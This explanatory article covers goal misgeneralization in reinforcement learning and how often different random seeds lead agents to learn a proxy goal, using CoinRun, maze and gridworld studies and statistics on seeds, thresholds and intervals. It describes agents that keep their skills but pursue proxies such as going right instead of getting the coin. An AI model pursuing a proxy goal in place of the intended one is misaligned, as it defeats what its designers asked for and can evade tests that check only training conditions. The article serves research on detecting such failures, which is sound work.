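# How often different random seeds learn a proxy goal in reinforcement learning experiments

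## Two goals that look the same in training, and what a random seed changes

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system keeps its skills in situations unlike its training but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Much of the experimental work on it uses simple video games and gridworlds, which are small worlds made of square cells. In the simplest of these experiments, two goals earn exactly the same reward throughout training, so the reward alone cannot determine which one the system ends up pursuing. The outcome may depend on the rest of the training setup, including the network, the algorithm, the level generator and the length of training. It may also depend on chance, which enters a training run through a number called the random seed.

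### Reinforcement learning and generated levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule that uses an observation to set the probabilities of actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and its weights (thousands or millions of adjustable numbers) determine how the agent acts.

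In a typical small example from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), an agent moves up, down, left or right through an 8 × 8 maze. It gains 1 point for reaching a coloured object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach one, so the best policy is to go straight to the object.

One attempt at a level is an episode, and the rewards of an episode add up to its return (usually with later rewards counting for a little less). Policy-gradient methods change the weights *w* in whatever direction raises the expected return *R*(*w*). Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, write that direction as

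$$\nabla_w R(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(\tau_{\geq t})\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid o_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $\pi_w(a_t \mid o_{t-1})$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_{t-1}$, and $r(\tau_{\geq t})$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The gradient of the logarithm is the change in weights that would make $a_t$ more likely. The algorithm multiplies that change by the return, so actions followed by a lot of reward become more common. Most of the game experiments on goal misgeneralization use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method in this family that limits how much one update can change the policy.

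Expected return depends only on the rewards a policy collects, so two policies that collect the same rewards in every training level have the same expected return, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

An agent that trains on a single fixed level can do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. To prevent this, researchers use an algorithm to generate levels with different layouts and object positions. The standard collection is Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on other levels. In almost every game the agents overfitted small training sets, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap in performance between familiar and new levels. Agents that trained on one fixed sequence of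 levels became good at the first several but learned almost nothing about the game in general.

That variety is necessary for studying goals, because an agent that has memorized a route has no skill to carry into a new level. It also takes a lot of compute. A standard PPO run on one Procgen game took about 24 hours of GPU time, and Cobbe and colleagues averaged their results over three or four seeds. The compute required is probably a large part of why so few studies have trained the same agent a hundred times.

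### The coin and the right-hand end

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, the first of the Procgen games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a game in which the character starts at the far left and must get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward.

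Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall and worth 10 points. The designer rewards getting the coin, which is the intended goal. Going to the right-hand end is a proxy goal, which earns the same 10 points in every training level. A level with the coin halfway along is a distinguishing level, because an agent that heads for the end may jump past the coin and earn nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses α for the share of distinguishing levels in training, so α is 0 when the coin is always at the end.

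When the coin's position changed at test time, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent remains competent but scores poorly once its surroundings change, because it seems to pursue a reward other than the one its designer chose.

The proxy need not match the intended goal perfectly in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a gridworld where apples earn a point, collisions with monsters cost a point, and shields protect against monsters but earn nothing. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had included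 evidence that distinguished the two goals, since shields never earned a reward, but a policy that favoured shields still did well enough.

Goal misgeneralization differs from loss of skill, as Shah and colleagues show with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is capability misgeneralization, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. It scored worse than it would have by standing still or moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. Their definition of goal misgeneralization therefore requires that the agent still be able to achieve the intended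 goal in the new setting.

The two failures may also call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. A better model would probably make the agent more competent in new environments. But if the agent has learned the wrong thing about reward, a better model could make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

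"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require an agent to have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues also use the word for goal-directed behaviour, and they offer a formal test for it, which compares how probable an agent's path is if it pursues some reward with how probable the path is if it follows an arbitrary fixed rule. On gridworld paths they scripted themselves, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the misgeneralizing path came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for the path that imitated a loss of skill. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

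Most experiments take a simpler approach. Brown and Young put two objects in a maze, run 100 episodes and record how often the agent reaches each object first. Saying that an agent prefers a red cross to a blue ring then means that it reached the cross first more often. Several descriptions of the agent's goal can fit the same counts. Langosco and colleagues point out that "go to the tall wall" would explain their basic CoinRun result as well as "go right" does, and they needed further experiments to choose between the two.

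### What a seed sets

Computers produce random numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In one gridworld study, *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), the seed fixes the network's initial weights, the order in which training maps appear, and the random draws that turn the policy's probabilities into moves. Repeating a run with the same seed reproduced the final weights bit for bit.

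Studies differ slightly in what a new seed changes. In the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a new seed changes both the initial weights and the training levels, whereas Reveron-Fonseca kept the same 64 training maps for every seed. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021), the seed also changes the agent's first random experiences and which past experiences are used for each update.

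These small differences can grow, because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. A different early move takes the agent to a different part of the level, which changes the update and produces a slightly different policy. That policy then gathers different experience. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes how unlucky initial weights or early actions can leave an agent permanently stuck with a poor policy.

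A few researchers have tried to find out which source of randomness matters most by holding some of them constant. Bjorck and colleagues, working on simulated bodies that learn to move, started pairs of runs from identical weights and identical first experiences, then let everything else vary. The scores within a pair were barely correlated. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared runs that differed only in initial weights with runs that differed only in exploration, and found no statistically significant difference in how much the results varied. However, both studies measured scores, and a starting point that hardly affects the score could still affect the goal. Most studies vary all the sources of randomness together, so when their agents split between two goals, we can attribute the split to the seed as a whole, but attributing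 it to the initial weights in particular would be a guess.

Researchers have known for years that seeds change scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warned that even an average over several seeds can mislead. Bjorck and colleagues trained one agent with 40 seeds on each of five tasks, and in a walking task, a few runs that never learned to walk accounted for most of the spread in scores. *Why2Speak* (2026) still had this problem. Three runs with the same reward objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on the study's main behavioural measure, so even the sign of the effect depended on the seed.

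A difference in goals is harder to notice than a difference in scores. A run that never learns to walk has a flat learning curve, but two CoinRun agents with different goals can both collect their 10 points in level after level. Telling them apart requires distinguishing levels, where the coin is somewhere else, because new levels from the same generator also put the coin at the right-hand end.

### Why count seeds?

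Shah and colleagues write that when two solutions are equally good, the one training finds depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as its initialization. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. These biases come from the training recipe, while the random effects come from the seed.

Suppose a researcher trains 100 agents with the same recipe but different seeds, excludes any that have lost their skill, and tests the rest on the same distinguishing levels. The proxy fraction is the share of these capable agents that prefer the proxy goal. It estimates *p*, the probability, over seeds, that a capable agent prefers the proxy goal. Capable agents almost always learn the proxy goal when *p* is near 1 and the intended goal when *p* is near 0. When *p* is near one half, which goal they learn depends on the seed.

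Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses almost the same question as an open problem for mathematicians. In a one-dimensional version of CoinRun, a two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play, with the coin in a random position in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over random initial weights, that the network follows "move right" in a state where "go to the coin" would lead the other way. For purely linear policies, it is a theorem that the outcome depends on how the input is encoded and not on the initial weights. Levine lists the problem as open for ordinary networks of finite width, even with only two hidden units and the coin always at the end. This problem is narrower than the experiments because it uses imitation instead of trial and error and varies only the initial weights. Levine writes that researchers currently observe which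 way a network extrapolates afterwards rather than predict it.

Whether the training recipe or the random seed determines an agent's goal matters to anyone who tests a trained system. If the recipe determines it, retraining with a new seed will repeat the error, so the recipe has to change, for example by moving the coin in some of the training levels. If the seed determines it, testers can learn little about the next run from testing one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say that a training procedure that produces two capable agents with different goals would be of considerable concern in advanced AI systems. They add that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might no longer hold after retraining with another seed.

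A few runs cannot settle which case applies. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour they saw was consistent across multiple seeds, which suggests that the training recipe determines the goal. But if each seed had a probability *p* = 0.7 of learning the proxy goal, three runs would all show it about one time in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and the results would look consistent. Averages can also hide differences between seeds. If 100 agents reach the coin first in half of their test levels on average, each agent may do so about half the time, or 50 agents may always do so and 50 never.

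## How an agent is scored, and how scores become a fraction of seeds

To find the fraction of seeds that learn a proxy goal, researchers test each agent on many levels to see what it tends to do, and they repeat training with many seeds to see how much that tendency varies. Before counting seeds, they also have to choose a measure of skill and decide how strong a tendency must be to count as a goal.

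### Which object does the agent reach first?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek provide a good model of the procedure. They trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested all of them on the same 1,000 levels, held out of training. Each test maze held two objects, such as a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar colour. Preference is again the share of levels in which an agent reached one object first. Because every agent faced the same levels, differences between their scores can't be due to some agents getting easier mazes.

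The original game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that this made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time, so an agent that went to the gem might not have seen the line. They redrew the objects, fixed the maze at 5 × 5 cells and removed dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent on the simpler game takes about 40 GPU minutes instead of about 40 GPU hours, so training 100 agents takes about 67 GPU hours instead of 4,000.

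Brown and Young also counted separately the episodes in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps, which keeps failures of skill out of the preference score. However, they trained each agent with a single seed, so their scores can't show how often the same training setup would lead to the same preference with other seeds.

An agent can also touch an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by testing an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. An agent that cares only about the gem will likewise run into the line first in about one maze in five, so they treat a score of 80% as full preference. The scale effectively runs from 20% to 80%, with 50% meaning no preference. They describe this test for only one agent, and the rate presumably depends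 on the size of the maze, so another game would need its own baseline.

Langosco and colleagues calculated a baseline of this kind for CoinRun, using the rate at which an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so they may still have been somewhat drawn to it. If the miss rate pools several seeds, though, we can't tell whether every agent was slightly drawn to the coin or a few were strongly drawn to it. For their maze test with a red line and a yellow gem, Langosco and colleagues instead dealt with accidental contact by leaving out the episodes in which the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

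### Has the agent kept its skills?

An agent's preference between objects means little if the agent hasn't learned to reach them. In the small mazes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill by average episode length rather than success, because even an agent that moves at random usually reaches an object before time runs out. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one took about 96.

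An agent's mean step count can also be misleading. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an agent could be fully capable in more than half of the levels and get stuck in the rest, which might give it a median of 4 steps and a mean of 200. They rarely saw this happen, but even a few failures can raise the mean a lot. If an agent takes 4 steps in 96% of levels and reaches a 500-step limit in the other 4%, its mean is about 24 steps. Reporting the median as well, or the share of levels in which the agent gets stuck, would distinguish an agent that is slow everywhere from one that occasionally gets stuck.

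Where the researcher measures skill also matters. Langosco and colleagues counted how often CoinRun agents died or got stuck in levels like those in training, where the coin is typically at the end, and measured goal misgeneralization separately in levels with the coin in a random place. This cleanly measures the skill an agent learned, but could miss skill that the agent loses when the scene changes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill in the test levels, which catches such losses but may make an agent that hesitates between two objects look less capable.

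Excluding agents that have lost their skill can change the measured fraction as well as the sample size. In one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's tests, the agents that preferred a red line showed some loss of skill, while those that preferred a green line did not. A strict cut-off on episode length would remove more agents from the red group than from the green group, which would shift the fraction. Researchers can deal with this by reporting the count under more than one cut-off, or by plotting preference against skill with a dot for each agent, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did.

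### A formal test for goals

Reaching an object first is indirect evidence of a goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal test builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which considers an object moving around a gridworld with coloured balloons. In an "agent" explanation, the object has a goal, such as reaching the red balloon, and usually takes an optimal step towards it. A "device" explanation is a table that gives an action for each immediate situation, with entries such as "turn left at a wall".

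Langosco and colleagues write the probability of a path τ under each kind of explanation as a weighted sum:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here *R* ranges over possible reward functions and *d* over possible devices, and the weights η give how plausible each one is before anyone sees the path. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the test and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate goal.

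The calculation is feasible in Langosco and colleagues' 20 × 20 gridworld, where each possible goal is a single square and a computer can find the best route to it. In CoinRun, the possible goals include the coin, the right-hand end, a tall wall and many other things on the screen. Langosco and colleagues say it's generally hard to define useful prior weights over goals. Training a new agent on each candidate reward would be one way to get the probability of a path given a goal, but they call this intractable in practice.

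A preference score avoids the problem by comparing only two goals, which the researcher picks in advance, so it can't detect a third. For example, an agent that always goes to the nearest object would score about 50% and look undecided, even though it follows a consistent rule.

### Where to draw the line

Counting seeds requires a threshold. A threshold of 80%, which represents full preference, would be too high because it would exclude about half of the agents with full preference. The levels in each test vary by chance, so an agent whose true preference is exactly 80% will score below 80% in about half of all tests.

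A more sensible rule might count an agent as preferring the gem if it scores above 70%, as preferring the line if it scores below 30%, and as having no clear preference in between. If an agent's true preference for the gem is 80%, its score over 1,000 levels has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so such agents would almost never fall into the middle group. Over 100 levels the standard error is 4 points, and a few of them would fall into it. A single threshold at 50% is simpler, but it assigns every agent without a clear preference to one goal or the other by chance.

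A yes-or-no verdict on a run can change when the same network is tested again. This happened with a different verdict in Reveron-Fonseca's gridworld experiments, where a run counted as having "acquired" a task if its success rate reached a threshold of at least 75% at two checks in a row, each on 32 maps. By this rule, 26 of 30 runs with one type of network acquired the task. Reveron-Fonseca then replayed the saved networks three more times, with the same weights and maps but new random draws for the actions, and the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs. Random variation in the tests accounted for 76% of the variance in the verdict, but only 16% of the variance in the same networks' final success rates.

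Preferences near 20% or 80% should be much more stable than this, because few agents would be close to the threshold. Still, replaying each saved agent takes little compute compared with training it, so a study that reports a fraction of seeds could also report how many agents changed category on a second test.

### Why an average is not a fraction of seeds

Agents that each waver between two goals can produce the same average score as agents that each pursue one goal consistently but differ in which one. Splitting the variance into within-seed and between-seed parts helps distinguish the two cases.

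Let $p_s$ be the preference of the agent with seed *s*, meaning the probability that it reaches the proxy first in a random test level, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of $p_s$ over seeds. Pick a seed at random, then a level at random, and write 1 if the agent reaches the proxy first and 0 otherwise. The variance of that number is $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, and it splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \mathbb{E}\left[p_s(1-p_s)\right] + \mathrm{Var}(p_s)$$

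The term $\mathbb{E}[p_s(1-p_s)]$ measures how unpredictable each agent is from level to level, while $\mathrm{Var}(p_s)$ measures how much the agents differ from each other. The average fixes only the sum. The following cases are illustrations, not experimental results, and all four have an average of 50%:

| Preferences of the agents | Variance within seeds | Variance between seeds |
|---|---|---|
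| Every agent at 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half at 100%, half at 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half at 80%, half at 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.167 | 0.083 |

If every agent is at 50%, the seed makes no difference and each agent favors neither goal. If half are at 100% and half at 0%, we can predict each agent's behavior completely from its seed. In the small mazes, accidental contact would make these same fully committed agents score 80% and 20%. Most of the variance would then be within seeds, even though every agent has a definite goal.

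Error bars can show how much agents vary, but not how their scores are distributed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* plots the mean return over seeds with a band of one standard error in its main figures. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of seeds gives the standard deviation between agents, but very different sets of scores can have similar standard deviations. With eight seeds, the expected standard error would be about 0.11 if agents were split equally between scores of 80% and 20%, and about 0.10 if their scores were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. These are too close to tell apart on a plot, yet half of the agents score 80% or more for preferring the proxy in the first case, and only a fifth do in the second.

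Studies of ordinary scores have found the same problem. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 agents with the same algorithm on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill. The mean return was about −425, but a typical agent got about −450 and some got about −250. They suggest also reporting a tolerance interval, a range that should contain a stated share of all agents, such as 90%. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, it doesn't shrink to zero width as the number of runs grows.

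*RLDISCOVER* (2026) has a clearer example from the same task. Each run of a new algorithm either solved the task, with a return of about −130, or failed with exactly −200. The mean return was −178.6 over three seeds, two of which happened to fail, and −144.9 over ten seeds. Neither mean describes any of the runs well. The useful result is the number of successes, which was 8 out of 10 for the new algorithm and 0 out of 10 for the older one.

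### What a small number of seeds can rule out

Testing an agent on more levels makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of agents. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes, for a study of language models, that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds. Similarly, testing eight maze agents on 1,000 levels each provides 8,000 episodes but only eight observations of what training produces.

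An exact binomial interval shows how much those observations can tell us. It includes every true rate that would make a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in either direction, happen with a probability of at least 2.5%. If none of *n* seeds learns the proxy goal, the upper limit *u* is the rate at which that outcome would have a probability of exactly 2.5%:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.025, \qquad u = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

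For eight seeds this gives 0.369. So a recipe that produces the proxy goal in more than a third of runs could still produce none in eight. These intervals are calculations for illustration, and they assume independent seeds and no mistakes in classifying the agents:

| Seeds with the proxy goal | Observed fraction | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% to 70.8% |
| 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% to 36.9% |
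| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 18.7% to 81.3% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 39.8% to 60.2% |
| 1 of 512 | 0.2% | 0.005% to 1.1% |

By symmetry, if all eight seeds learn the proxy goal, the true rate could be anywhere from 63.1% to 100%. Eight matching runs are good evidence that the recipe produces the proxy goal more often than not, but they don't show that it almost always does.

Some reinforcement learning studies already report intervals like these. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) counts how many of 50 seeds reach the second phase of a task in most of their test episodes, then gives an interval for the probability that a new seed would do so. The interval is 0% to 7.1% when no seed does and 92.9% to 100% when all of them do. Estimating a proxy fraction takes the same steps: scoring each agent over many episodes, applying a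 threshold, counting the seeds and stating the uncertainty.

The 1 of 512 in the table comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who found a single capable agent with an unusual preference among 512. Its interval needs extra caution because they found that agent by searching two scores in each of 11 tests for anything odd. Finding a behaviour that only one agent shows is much less surprising when searching so many scores than when testing for a behaviour specified in advance.

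Researchers often check a result by training again with another seed. If a recipe leads to its more common goal with probability *q*, and otherwise to the other goal, two independent runs share a goal with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The chance that two seeds agree is 50% for *q* = 0.5, 82% for *q* = 0.9 and 98% for *q* = 0.99. A disagreement shows that the recipe can produce both goals. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the recipe consistently produces one goal, because it is only about twice as likely when *q* = 0.99 as when *q* = 0.5.

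### How many seeds are enough?

Most work on this question is about comparing the average scores of two algorithms, and it began with results that showed apparent differences between runs of the same algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* describes ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five, whose learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five seeds, all running the same algorithm, and also got a significant difference (p = 0.031).

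Colas and colleagues recommend choosing the number of seeds with a power analysis, which calculates how many runs a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. They advise first doing at least 20 pilot runs to estimate how much scores vary, because smaller samples tend to underestimate the variation and so lead to studies with too few runs.

The number of seeds a study needs rises quickly as the difference between versions gets smaller. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning on pretrained models. If the standard deviation between seeds is about 5 percentage points, a study needs 16 seeds per version to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain.

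A proxy fraction is harder to estimate precisely because each seed contributes only a yes or a no. When the fraction is near 50%, the standard deviation of a single seed's result is about 50 percentage points, so a handful of seeds can reveal only a large effect of the recipe. As a rough illustration, a study would need about 385 capable agents per recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the proxy fraction from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 17 per recipe to have the same chance of detecting a change from 50% to 90%.

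Reveron-Fonseca calculated that fewer seeds are needed to detect a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task, 93 with one test per run or 46 with three more tests. One of the two networks never acquired the task, so only the other added variation. Detecting a 10-point difference in average success took only 11 seeds, which gives researchers a practical reason to report averages even when their question is about individual agents.

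A few seeds can easily miss a rare outcome. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that fails badly in about 5% of runs, and note that ten runs have about a 60% chance of containing no failures (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which used 250 runs for each setting, similarly warns that three seeds will most likely show only the successful group of runs and miss the unstable ones. A researcher needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 5% outcome at least once, and about 1,500 for a goal that one seed in 500 learns.

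## When the training levels never separate the two goals

When no training level separates the two goals, the reward can't favour either one. In the best-known experiments, researchers nonetheless found the proxy goal in run after run, rather than a split between seeds. How much we can learn about the proxy fraction from these results depends on how many seeds the researchers trained and whether they examined each agent individually.

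### Three games with the same recipe

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) described the CoinRun result and several maze experiments, and Langosco and colleagues added further tests in their 2022 paper. All the agents learned with PPO. They used a convolutional network modelled on IMPALA, an earlier system for training agents on many machines at once, but without the recurrent part that provides memory. Each agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one V100 GPU. At that rate, training a hundred seeds on a single game would take about 3,000 GPU hours.

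In CoinRun, the agent generally ignored the coin when the researchers moved it, though it sometimes ran into the coin by accident. An agent trained on a maze game behaved similarly. Procgen's original maze game puts cheese at a random spot, but the researchers trained the agent on a version where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the trained agent in the original game, it ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

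Keys and Chests is a little different because the proxy is imperfect. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing so instead of opening the remaining chests.

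Most of this behaviour reduced the agent's discounted reward only slightly. Each step of delay multiplied the value of a future reward by 0.999, so a 50-step detour for spare keys would lower the value of the last chest by only about 5%. The behaviour is also harder to classify than the behaviour in the other two games, because the agent did visit chests. A researcher counting seeds would have to decide how many useless keys an agent may collect before it counts as pursuing keys.

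### How strong is "consistent across seeds"?

Langosco and colleagues say the behaviour was consistent, but they don't say how many seeds they based this on or give a result for each one. Their statement is still some evidence against seeds splitting evenly between the two goals. If each seed had a 50% chance of learning the proxy goal, five seeds would all learn it only about 3% of the time.

However, the statement is still compatible with a sizeable minority of exceptions. Even if ten out of ten seeds learned the proxy goal, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 69% to 100%. Agents described as "consistent" could also differ in degree, since one that misses the coin in 60% of levels and one that misses it in 95% might both seem to ignore it.

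Shah and colleagues provide better evidence for CoinRun, because they repeated the experiment with ten seeds, a different learning algorithm (V-MPO), and a network that did have a memory. For each seed, they kept the saved network with the highest mean reward during training and ran it for 1,000 episodes. The agents trained with the coin at the end again typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. Making the coin invisible barely changed their average reward.

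Shah and colleagues report only the average over the ten seeds, but we can still use it to estimate how many agents learned to go to the coin. Such an agent would score close to 10 when it could see the coin and much less when it couldn't. If accidental contact with the coin were worth 5 points on average, for example, one coin-seeking agent among ten would raise the average by about half a point when the coin was visible. That difference would probably have shown up, and several such agents would have been hard to miss. So I'd guess that at least nine of the ten agents went for the end of the level, though nobody measured that number.

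That two teams with different algorithms and networks got the same result also suggests that the proxy goal isn't a quirk of one implementation.

### An agent whose policy and value estimate disagree

Even one training run can produce more than one proxy, because PPO trains two things together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimate helps judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but only the actor is used at test time.

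Langosco and colleagues first tested what the CoinRun critic's value estimates depended on. They gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned a proxy too. Attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the estimate, picked out the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

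They then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, then fell as the agent walked on. The actor's proxy was "move right", while the critic's was closer to "be at the wall".

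The 114 cases aren't 114 seeds, but they make it harder to assign each seed a single goal. The fraction of seeds that learn a proxy always depends on which goals the test levels can distinguish. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks the wall and an agent that moves right end up in the same place, so a count of agents that skip the coin includes both. Ten seeds could all pursue a proxy in that test and still behave differently from one another when the wall becomes permeable.

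### One network that goes to both places

A network can also switch between goals from one maze to the next. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it with the cheese outside that region and kept the 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverge.

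The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. In many of the others it went towards the corner, and in some it went to neither. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so the choice wasn't just random. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner or to the fork in the route. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how soon the agent gets its reward. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues the cheese partly because it sees it nearby.

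A preference score of 71.4% partly reflects where the cheese was in the test mazes, so it can't be read simply as a mild preference for cheese. Putting the cheese further away would probably lower the same network's score, possibly below a 50% threshold.

The network's internal workings also suggest two goals. In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a large value often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. Mini and colleagues also made the agent less likely to go to the cheese by subtracting the activity that the cheese normally caused. Adding the activity associated with a reachable corner made the agent more likely to go to that corner, and doing both at once had both effects. So a network whose agent doesn't go to the cheese in a particular maze may still have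 internal mechanisms for pursuing it.

All of these results come from one network, and the evidence on other networks doesn't separate the effect of the seed from that of the training setup. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, but each had a different training region for the cheese, from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. The networks with the two smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top right-hand 5 × 5 squares. For the other 13, Mini and colleagues repeated their analysis on about 550 mazes each. All 13 were less likely to pursue the cheese when the route to it from the fork was longer or when it was farther from the corner. The effect of straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was less consistent, with the same direction in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite direction in one. Because there was only one network per region, the reversal could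 come from the region, the seed or the small sample of mazes.

### Gridworlds and the seeds left out of the average

Shah and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld with apples, shields and monsters, using episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and ten seeds per length. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps in total. They then tested the agents in 200-step episodes on a 14 × 14 grid that started with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had seen situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents.

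Shah and colleagues discarded the best and worst of the ten seeds for each episode length before averaging. This makes the average more stable, but it can remove agents that matter when counting how many seeds learned each goal. An agent that learned to switch to apples once the monsters were gone might well have been the best performer. If each run had a 10% chance of producing such an agent, ten seeds would include exactly one about 39% of the time, and trimming could remove it from the results.

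Shah and colleagues place the 25-step agents midway between seeking shields only when monsters are present and always seeking them. That describes the average of the remaining eight agents, and individual agents may have been nearer either end.

In their second gridworld, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and learns continuously in a world that never resets. The probability that a new tree appears depends on the number *n* still standing:

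$$r = \max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right)$$

With the study's values ($r_{\max} = 0.3$, $r_{\min} = 10^{-6}$ and $n_{\max} = 10$), the probability is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one and one in a million with none. The intended goal is to chop sustainably, and the proxy goal is to chop as fast as possible. While the agent is still bad at chopping, both goals lead to much the same behavior, because getting better at chopping always helps with both.

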